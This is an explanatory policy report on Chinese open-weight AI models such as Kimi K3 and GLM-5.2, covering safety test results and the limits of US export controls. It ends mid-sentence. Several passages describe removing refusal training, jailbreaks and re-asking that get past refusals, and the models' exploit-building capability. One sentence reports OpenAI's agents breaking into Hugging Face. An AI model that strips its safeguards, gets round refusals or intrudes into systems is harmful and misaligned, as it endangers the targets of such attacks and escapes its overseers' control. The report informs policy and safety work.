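# Open-weight AI models built abroad: where export controls stop and how far cooperation with China can go

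## Open-weight models and why a release cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, alter and run. Chinese companies lead in developing these models, and developers in many other countries build on what they publish. A government worried about misuse can respond in two broad ways. It can restrict what crosses its borders, which the United States does through export controls that require a licence before some goods, software and technology leave the country. Or it can seek an agreement with the government whose law binds the developer, in this case Beijing. Both approaches are limited because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

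Kimi K3 is a recent example. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced it on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest openly available model at the time, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

### What the file contains

A language model turns text into numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the predictions are good. All of the trained model's abilities, from translating Portuguese to finding a bug in a web browser, depend on these weights, so anyone who has the file containing them has access to those abilities.

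K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the US platform on which developers share models, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day they appeared. That is a little over half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a "mixture of experts" in which 16 of 896 sub-networks process any given fragment of text, so that 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, are active at once. The design saves computation but little memory, because the processors need the whole file within reach. A single Nvidia H200 chip, with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold less than a tenth of it. Running K3 therefore takes a rack of servers, which users can rent, but most don't need to run it themselves. On 27 July, Willison found seven providers already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace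 that passes developers' requests on to whichever host they choose, and most of them charged the same as Moonshot.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to a service run by the developer or a partner. K3 was closed in practice for its first eleven days. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), outside developers could use it from launch day but could not yet inspect it, modify it or run it themselves.

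People often call such models "open source", which causes confusion. Programmers can read, correct and recompile source code, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way. Nor can anyone rebuild the model from them without the training data and training code, which developers seldom publish. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what AI companies make available, lists Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, as having its weights on Hugging Face and a code repository without training code. For K3, Moonshot added a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

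The licence is also not open-source in the usual sense. Lv calls it a modified version of the MIT licence, which is short and very permissive, but the terms Willison quotes are much more restrictive. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3 if its revenue and that of its affiliates together exceed $20 million over twelve months. Willison observes that Moonshot's own materials use only the term "open weight".

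### What changes on the day of release

On 26 July every request to K3 went through a service that Moonshot controlled or had authorised. A developer in that position can log requests, screen them with classifiers (smaller models that look for dangerous content), ban a customer, fix a newly found weakness, or switch the model off. These measures are among the model's safeguards, which make it refuse or fail at harmful tasks. Other safeguards are built into the weights, chiefly through refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests.

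Once the file is public, it gets copied to hosting companies and private machines, and a copy of a copy works as well as the original. If Moonshot deleted its page on Hugging Face, all the existing copies would still work.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, studied a model from another Beijing company in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, without sending a query to Z.ai. Z.ai could not see what they asked the model, and it would not be able to see what a criminal asked after doing the same.

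Fixes also stop working once a model's weights are public. Moonshot can publish a corrected K3, but nobody who has the old version needs to switch. Users of a web browser install updates because the flaws endanger them, whereas someone who wants a model's help with an attack has reason to keep the uncorrected version because the flaw is useful to them.

The remaining safeguards are built into the weights, so they stay with the model when it is downloaded, but they can be removed. Anyone who can train a model further can train it to stop refusing requests, and CAISI also mentions "abliteration", which alters a model so that it no longer refuses. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that holders of the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Research on safeguards that resist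 removal continues. UK AISI judges that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could lower the risk.

A developer can delay releasing a model's weights. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By 16 October, *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, listed GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for cyber capability. Staged access gives defenders useful time to prepare, but only until the weights are released.

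The permanence that makes a release risky is also much of its appeal. UK AISI points out that an open-weight model can run without sending any data back to its maker, costs only the computing, and cannot change or vanish because a supplier decides so; some safety research, including its own, depends on access to weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, a law professor's comparison of Chinese AI with Huawei's telecom business, grants that a weight file differs from a Huawei switch in just this respect, since the vendor gives up its hold when the file ships. (She thinks the dependence comes back by other routes, through chips, cloud services and the wait for the next version.)

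Defenders have already used an open-weight model to investigate an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, according to Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* identifies the model as GLM-5.2 and reports the argument that followed. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies that hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which change tactics in a week.

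### Who builds them and who uses them

The best-known Chinese developers are Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Not all of their models are open. A table of models from Epoch AI lists one large Qwen3 model from 2025 as downloadable, but the larger Qwen3-Max as available only through Alibaba's service. American companies also release open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, but they do not publish the weights of their strongest models.

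According to a Mozilla report that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured by the amount of text processed, were Chinese and open-weight. This is the clearest recent figure on use, but it describes developers who choose among hosts, not the whole market. It leaves out people who talk to ChatGPT directly and companies that run a model on their own machines.

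A model's downloads do not depend only on its quality. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the most capable Chinese model to that date. In its first month, users downloaded it from Hugging Face a tenth as often as they had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 in the same period after its release, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. Download counts also leave out people who use a model through a hosting service, an omission that matters more as models grow too big to run on an ordinary computer.

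Use after download is even harder to count. Developers train published models further for a language or a trade, producing new models with new owners, often in another country. Sharma reports that the flagship regional models of Southeast Asia deliberately mix American and Chinese bases to avoid relying on either supplier. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, which consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Washington could press Malaysia because the government had announced its choice publicly, but it has no comparable leverage over a firm that downloads the same model without telling anyone.

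### How far behind the best closed models they are

How much a release matters depends on what the model can do. This is usually measured as a lag in months, which is the age of the closed model that the new open-weight model has just matched. Three organizations publish such figures, and they disagree partly because they measure different things.

| Measured by | Date (2026) | Capability | Open-weight model | Lag |
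|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 1 May | General, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 29 May | General, combined index | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | 8 July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July | Cyber only | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | 16 October | Cyber only | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate of the gap in months is less certain than it looks, because the models' confidence intervals can overlap. On the index, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8.

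CAISI uses a method from school testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits this formula to a table of successes and failures to get one ability score per model. On its scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about fourteen times as high.

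The choice of tests probably explains a good part of why CAISI finds a gap of 8 months where Epoch AI finds 4. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on. V4 Pro did notably worse on those two than on the tests in DeepSeek's own report, which put it only about 2 months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that people who run private tests often reach Chinese models through third-party hosts, and that a host that serves a model badly makes the gap look wider. That objection applies less to CAISI's figure, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores as a check.

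UK AISI measured cyber capability in two ways. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released 4 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released 5 months before it. The longer test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly 7 months earlier. The gap had narrowed, since open-weight models from January to September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

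These numbers cover only cyber tasks, and the institute says they cannot be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities. It considers the network simulations the weaker evidence because there are few of them. It declines to predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

A model only a few months behind the frontier can be much less capable if the frontier advanced sharply during those months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, four days before the weights were released, tested K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never reached arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the strongest American models reached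 it on an average of 20 of the 41. On the network simulation, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

K3 completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten, which the average does not show. The UK AISI and CAISI assessment takes this to mean that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if it is given initial access and told to attack. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. The assessment also rests on few tests, which it attributes to how K3 was hosted at the time.

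Cost also matters, because an attacker who can afford many attempts has less need of the best model. UK AISI estimates that, at list prices, a full-length run on the network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet sent to users into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

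### What safety tests of the Chinese models found

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and safeguard tests check whether it will do it for someone with bad intentions. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 are the fullest public set for a recent Chinese model, and their results are mixed.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (wordings meant to get a model past its refusals). It refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step with no stated malicious purpose. The safeguards evidently responded more to how a request was phrased than to the work it involved. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It resisted all 31 public agent-hijacking attacks, in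 which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads during a task.

The samples are small, and the biology test scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answer was correct. The more serious limit is that CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The same test on a closed American model measures what the public actually gets, including the classifiers, but a determined attacker can alter GLM-5.2's released weights and has no reason to use the original version.

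The other tests had similar results on cyber work. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint British and American assessment. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

CAISI also tests for political censorship, which is separate from dangerous capability. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in CAISI's set, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

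A model's weights are only part of what an attacker needs. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to the "harness", the software that lets a model act by itself, run code and open files. People other than the model's developers write that software, in other places, and no rule about weights covers it.

Moonshot, a company in Beijing, built K3. An American platform distributes it, hosts that answer to neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can run it, and anyone with a credit card can use it from almost anywhere. US export rules generally do not cover technology once it is public, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models does not extend to open ones. It is unclear who can govern a model built by a company in one country, run by a host in a second and misused by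 someone in a third.

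## What US export law reaches and where it stops

Whether a company needs a US licence to send an AI model abroad depends first on whether the model is "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules on goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. If it isn't, Commerce has little power over where the model goes, even if it is dangerous.

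### How an item comes under the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers the EAR, publishes the tests in section 734.3. Under the simplest test, location, everything in the United States is subject to the EAR no matter who made it, including goods only passing through from one foreign country to another. A file that a Chinese company keeps on a server in Virginia counts as being in the United States.

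Items of US origin are also subject to the EAR, even after they leave the United States. A dealer in Dubai who buys American chips may need a US licence to resell them to a customer in Shenzhen.

A product made abroad falls under US export rules if it contains enough controlled American content. The threshold is 25% of the product's value for most destinations and 10% for the few countries under the heaviest US embargoes. For some sensitive items, any amount is enough.

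The foreign direct product rule goes furthest, because it can apply to products with no American content. Under section 734.9 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or the plant's major equipment, is such a product. A chip made in Taiwan on machines built from American designs can therefore need a US licence to go to China. The rule has several versions, each limited to certain technologies, products and destinations.

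Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on its classification on the Commerce Control List, its destination, its end use and its recipient. Items that no entry on the list describes are classified as EAR99, and exporters can send most of them to most places without a licence.

Suppose a Beijing company trains a language model in China. Its weights are not in the United States and did not originate there. Because they are only numbers, they contain no American parts or code. US export law can therefore reach them only through the foreign direct product rule, and only if a version of that rule names weights as a product. One version did from January 2025, as described below.

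### Controls on Americans and on listed firms

Commerce can also restrict the activities of US persons, even where no item is subject to the EAR. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, gives the president power over certain high-risk activities of US persons, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. A US person is a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere, a company organised under US law, or anyone physically in the United States.

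Under section 744.6 of the EAR, US persons need a licence to support foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, or military-intelligence work for China and some other countries. Since October 2022 they have also needed one to support the production of advanced chips in China. "Support" includes services and employment, so an American engineer who maintains equipment at an advanced Chinese chip factory needs a licence even if every machine there is Japanese. Training a general-purpose language model is not a listed activity, so an American could work on Kimi K3 for Moonshot without breaking this rule, unless they knew that the work served one of the listed purposes.

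The Entity List restricts supply to the foreign organisations it names. Anyone sending them items subject to the EAR needs a licence, and Commerce usually applies a presumption of refusal. For most listed firms, the requirement covers all such items, including ordinary EAR99 goods, and it binds foreign suppliers as well as American ones. For Huawei and some others, a special version of the foreign direct product rule extends it to chips that foreign factories make with US technology. Commerce widened the list in September 2025 to cover affiliates of listed firms, then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

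An Entity List entry restricts supplying the listed firm, so it does not stop anyone from buying from the firm or downloading what it publishes. Commerce added Zhipu, the Beijing company now called Z.ai, to the list in January 2025. Z.ai has since released a series of open-weight models, and CAISI downloaded one of them for its tests.

### The exclusion for published information

Section 734.3 also excludes some items from the EAR, including "published" technology and software. The Code of Federal Regulations defines unclassified technology or software as published when it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include open libraries, conferences that anyone interested can attend, and posting on publicly available internet sites. A related exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish,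 but it no longer applies if they or their employer decide to keep the results proprietary.

Commerce can therefore require a licence for model weights that an American developer has not published, as it can for other technology. Once the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, the EAR no longer covers them, even though the file is the same and many more people can misuse it.

K3's licence complicates this slightly because it restricts commercial use by large hosting businesses. K3 probably still counts as published, since the licence limits what some companies may do with the file rather than who may pass it on. But the wording is open to dispute, and Commerce decides whether an item is subject to the EAR.

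The exclusion has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets certain conditions. Files for making guns also stay under the EAR if they are on the internet in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

### The encryption lawsuits

The encryption exception goes back to a dispute in the 1990s, in which courts considered whether the government could deny encryption the published-information exclusion. The exclusion is older than that dispute, though people often cite the dispute as its origin.

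Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department, which then controlled encryption as a munition, told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. The next year a federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that people had to ask permission before they spoke. President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's rules at the end of 1996, and Bernstein continued his suit against the new rules. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him by two to one, chiefly because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

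The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case before more judges. In January 2000, before they could decide, Commerce loosened the rules so that developers could post encryption source code if they notified the government. Bernstein's suit ended without a final judgment on the question. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the export rules violated the amendment.

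The precedent is weaker than its reputation, and it may not apply to weights. The judges protected source code because programmers read it and exchange ideas through it. The 1999 panel expressly declined to rule on object code, which only machines read. Weights are closer to object code, since nobody can read them as text. But researchers do study weights directly, and a court might treat publishing them as part of scientific exchange.

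The dispute also left the EAR treating printed encryption code differently from electronic copies. According to a note that BIS still prints under section 734.3, the regulations cover encryption source code on a diskette but not the same code in a printed book. Programmers used this distinction in the 1990s to ship the source code of PGP, an email encryption program, out of the United States as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer.

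### The 2025 rule on model weights

Commerce first wrote an export control for AI weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule gave 18 close allies nearly unrestricted access, gave arms-embargoed countries such as China none, and capped access for a large middle group.

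Entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List covered model weights. It required a licence to export to any country the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Under an exception, companies based in the United States and the allied countries could store such weights abroad without a licence, outside the embargoed countries, if the data centre met strict security standards.

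The rule also applied to some weights trained abroad. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, includes a new "AI model weights" version of the foreign direct product rule. This version treated a data centre much as older versions treated a chip factory. Weights that fitted entry 4E091 were subject to the EAR if a plant outside the United States had produced them and the plant, or a major component of it, was itself subject to the EAR and in one of the advanced-chip categories. On paper, a Chinese company that trained a large closed model in Beijing on Nvidia's advanced chips would therefore have needed a US licence to send the weights to Singapore. The text covered components "made in the United States or a foreign country", so a Chinese-designed chip could also have brought the weights under the rule if the chip was subject to the EAR. A note extended the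 rule to models that someone had later fine-tuned or compressed.

None of this applied to open-weight models. The archived text exempts "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The rule also left out closed models less capable than the best open one, even above 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Commerce evidently saw no point in licensing an ability that anyone could already download. A developer could ask Commerce to confirm that its closed model had used less computing than would be needed to match the best published model's average score on common benchmarks. The definition of "published" did not depend on nationality, so each strong Chinese release could have freed American closed models of the same strength from control.

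K3 would probably have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 operations even as a closed model. A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters active at once and D is the number of text fragments the model trains on. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, D would have to be about 160 trillion for C to reach 10^26. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning after the main run, but that would have to be enormous to bring the total up to the threshold.

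On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Accounts often say that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that month, but GAO found a year later that it was still legally in effect. Commerce had told GAO that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rulemaking was complete. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the interim rule that formally rescinded it, which took effect on 19 November 2026. In the eighteen months between the press release and the rescission, the US had a control on closed weights that it had promised not to apply. The new rule concerns what the BIS (2026) announcement calls "remote access" to advanced chips, which is different from access to weights.

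### The order to Anthropic

Commerce restricted AI models in 2026 without the Diffusion Rule. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' safeguards on cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the order the first use of US export controls on an AI model. By 1 July, when they wrote, Commerce had reversed its ban on Fable 5, but the administration had extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

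A company that runs a closed model may be exporting the model's replies when foreigners use it, even though the weights stay where they are. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's output can be controlled technology if it contains, for example, the details needed to produce a controlled radar component. The company is then the exporter, since it decides who gets access. The exclusion for published information does not automatically apply, because an answer written for one user has not been made public. Civil liability is strict, so a company can be liable even if a user tricked the model. The argument covers only closed models, not open weights.

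Commerce had long taken a narrower view of cloud computing. WilmerHale quotes the department's advice that a company renting out computing power exports nothing, because it sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The June order went further than either position by barring foreign nationals from using the models at all, even to get harmless answers.

"Foreign nationals" includes people inside the United States, because the EAR treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. The EAR does not treat US citizens or permanent residents as foreign, wherever they were born. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate the effect when they say such a ban bars most of the American labs' engineers from their best models. Their figure is that up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born, but many of those people are now citizens or permanent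 residents.

Whatever its legal basis, the order had an immediate effect because Anthropic is an American company, held the only authorised copies of the weights, and routed every request through a service that it or a partner controlled. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose export controls on models, say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, but it may well have chosen the release date and sales pitch in response. Commerce could not issue a comparable order for GLM-5.2 because its developer was in Beijing and the weights were already public.

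### Following one model to Jakarta

Suppose a company in Jakarta wants to use Huawei chips to run K3, a model that Moonshot trained in China and posted on Hugging Face. Suppose also that a Chinese site hosts a copy in case the American page disappears.

US law applies to the hardware Moonshot trains on. The most advanced American chips need a licence if they are going to a company headquartered in China, even if its data centre is elsewhere (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, reporting Commerce guidance of May 2026). The November rule adds limits on renting such chips abroad. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would extend the licence requirement to everything else under the EAR. These measures could delay K3's successor or make it smaller. They do not affect K3's finished weights, which are a foreign product that no current version of the foreign direct product rule appears to name.

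If Moonshot uploaded the file to a private Hugging Face folder on an American server the day before release, the file was briefly subject to the EAR, because it was in the United States and not yet published. Sending it back out would have been an export, though probably of an EAR99 item that needed no licence for Indonesia. Once Moonshot made the page public, the exclusion for published material applied and the file was no longer subject to the EAR. Listing Moonshot then would mean that Hugging Face needed a licence to supply it with controlled items, but would not by itself require Hugging Face to stop offering Moonshot's file to others. A cautious platform might do so anyway, but Z.ai's models stayed up.

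No US rule applies to the Chinese copy. If Moonshot uploads it directly from Beijing, that copy never enters the United States, and taking down the Hugging Face page would not affect it.

The Jakarta company can therefore choose where to download. A download from Hugging Face crosses the US border but involves published technology. A download from the Chinese site is a transfer of a foreign file between two foreign countries by people who are not US persons. The US government's remaining influence is indirect, because a company that hopes to buy advanced American chips has a reason to care what the government thinks of it. Since 19 November, those chips have needed a licence to go to Indonesia unless the recipient has a US parent, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

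US law applies most directly when the company uses its Huawei machines. In May 2025, Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. The BIS guidance is milder, stating that using them "risks violating" the rules, as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

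The reasoning rests on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to use or deal in an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has broken the rules with it. Huawei is on the Entity List, so if a factory used US technology to make Huawei's chips without a licence, the chips are subject to the EAR and a violation has already happened. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, Commerce therefore advises buyers to check that the chip's designer had permission to send its production technology to the factory and that the factory had permission to send the finished chip back. A customer in Jakarta can hardly find out whether either permission was given.

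This could deter a bank, or any firm that needs American suppliers, much as American pressure deterred Malaysia's government. But the violation depends on the chip, so the same company could run K3 on other hardware, or pay a foreign host to run it, without triggering General Prohibition 10.

### Is there really no legal tool?

K3's route suggests that current US rules give Washington almost no legal tool for controlling the weights of a foreign model that is already public. This does not mean that the US government lacks the power to write different rules.

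Commerce wrote the exclusion for published information and can amend it. In 2020 it added an exception that keeps gun files under control even when anyone can download them, because a machine can use them directly to make a weapon. Commerce could similarly keep published models above some level of capability subject to the EAR. To cover models trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR, it could use the Diffusion Rule's foreign direct product provision as a template.

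Such a rule would meet serious legal objections. American platforms and researchers have First Amendment rights, and since 1965 the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive publications from abroad. Moonshot itself could not rely on the First Amendment for what it does in Beijing, since the Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Financial sanctions on Moonshot would face another legal limit, because Congress has exempted "informational materials" from the president's emergency economic powers, though it is unsettled whether model weights qualify.

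Doubts about its legal authority may not deter Commerce. It asked Congress for a law letting it control remote access to chips, and when the bill did not pass, it issued the November rule anyway. WilmerHale questions whether the statute supports the entire rule.

Even a better-drafted rule would be hard to enforce. To apply a foreign direct product rule to K3, Commerce would have to show which chips Moonshot used. It could not reliably determine that from the weights file, so it would need evidence from inside Chinese data centres or their supply chains. Commerce would also have to find the copies of the weights. In 2013 the State Department ordered a Texas group, Defense Distributed, to take down the plans for a printable pistol. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies kept circulating.

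A rule could still change how most people get K3. Hugging Face and American companies that host the model would probably comply. Few users can run K3 themselves, so losing those hosts would affect them more than if K3 were a small model. They could move to hosts abroad, but those would be slower, more expensive or less trusted. An attacker who already has the file and can rent a rack of servers would lose very little. American developers would be the most certain to obey, because OpenAI and Google could not publish models like gpt-oss and Gemma outside the reach of US courts.

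An order works only before a model is released, while one company holds the file. The Commerce Department could give Anthropic such an order in June. When Moonshot held K3 back for eleven days in July, only the Chinese government could have ordered a longer delay.

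## The case for acting alone: chips, copied outputs and limits on use

The Commerce Department cannot order a company in Beijing not to release a model. Some American analysts and officials think it doesn't need to, because the United States controls much of what goes into a Chinese model and a large part of the market for it. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department makes this case most fully in the Just Security essay *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The essay concedes that no ban can remove K3 from the servers that already hold it, and urges Washington to make K3's successors harder to build.

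Weights don't improve by themselves after release, while closed models keep getting better, so K3 should become less dangerous as defenders get stronger tools. The capability of the next release therefore matters more than what happens to the last one. Training that next model takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies make and which Commerce can count and license, unlike a file. Chinese developers also train on the answers of American models, and American companies can close the accounts they use. Neither measure requires Beijing to keep a promise or admit inspectors.

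Published models improve somewhat because other people train them further. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 models that others had derived from such releases. In every size class, the best derived models repeatedly equalled or beat the originals. The advantage was smaller for larger models, so a model as large as K3 may gain less.

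### Chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or make such chips.

Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed just inside the 2022 limits, which depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with one another. It reduced that speed in the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train its V3 and R1 models. In October 2023 Commerce switched to measuring performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop chips reaching China through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security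 brought more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under US control with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had built to fit the 2023 limits, and about three months later it allowed them again. In January 2026 Commerce loosened the controls further by agreeing to consider applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. By Commerce's measure, the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing power. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States and could send China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers. Chips are also leverage in trade talks with Beijing, which may explain some of these reversals.

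Banned chips have also reached China despite the controls. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that $1 billion worth had entered the country since April of that year. Chinese companies could also use chips abroad without importing any. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) named Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies training models in Southeast Asian data centres. According to Mondaq, Commerce warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. But it did not require a licence simply because the customer was a Chinese company.

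### The November rule on overseas data centres

The rule that Commerce announced on 16 November 2026 fills that gap for large clusters. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Companies from other countries under a US arms embargo face the same limit. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre if the operator later rents them to a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also covers customers that train or supply models for Chinese companies, so using an intermediary doesn't avoid it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).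 Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to roughly 750 H100s. If those chips ran for a year at 40% of their top speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, they would perform

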